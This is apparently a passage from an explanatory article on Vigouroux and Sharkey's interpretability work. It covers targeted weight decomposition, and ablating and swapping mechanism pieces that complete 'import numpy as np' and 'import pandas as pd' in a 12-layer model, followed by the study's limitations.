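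Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computing power. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore split up only the mechanisms that a model uses on chosen inputs, and leave the rest of each matrix as one large remainder. They also train on ordinary text, so that the pieces they find don't interfere with it. Extracting the pieces that the four-layer model needs for CSS, the language that styles web pages, took about 7% of the computing power of the full decomposition.

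They also applied it to a 12-layer model that had learned two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". They found 248 pieces, some specific to one of the two lines. Ablating the pieces specific to a line erased its completion with almost no effect on other text. They then took two pairs of pieces and swapped the directions that the pieces in each pair write. After the swap, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions for most other text barely changed.

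This is good evidence that the pieces carry separate connections, because the training didn't reward pieces for being swappable, and the researchers tried only the two pairs they report. But short memorised phrases are easy test cases, as Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge. Models sometimes have several mechanisms for the same task, and the method might keep one and leave the others in the remainder. Their 12-layer model is also only about the size of GPT-2 small, whereas researchers have traced circuits of learned features in commercial models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku.
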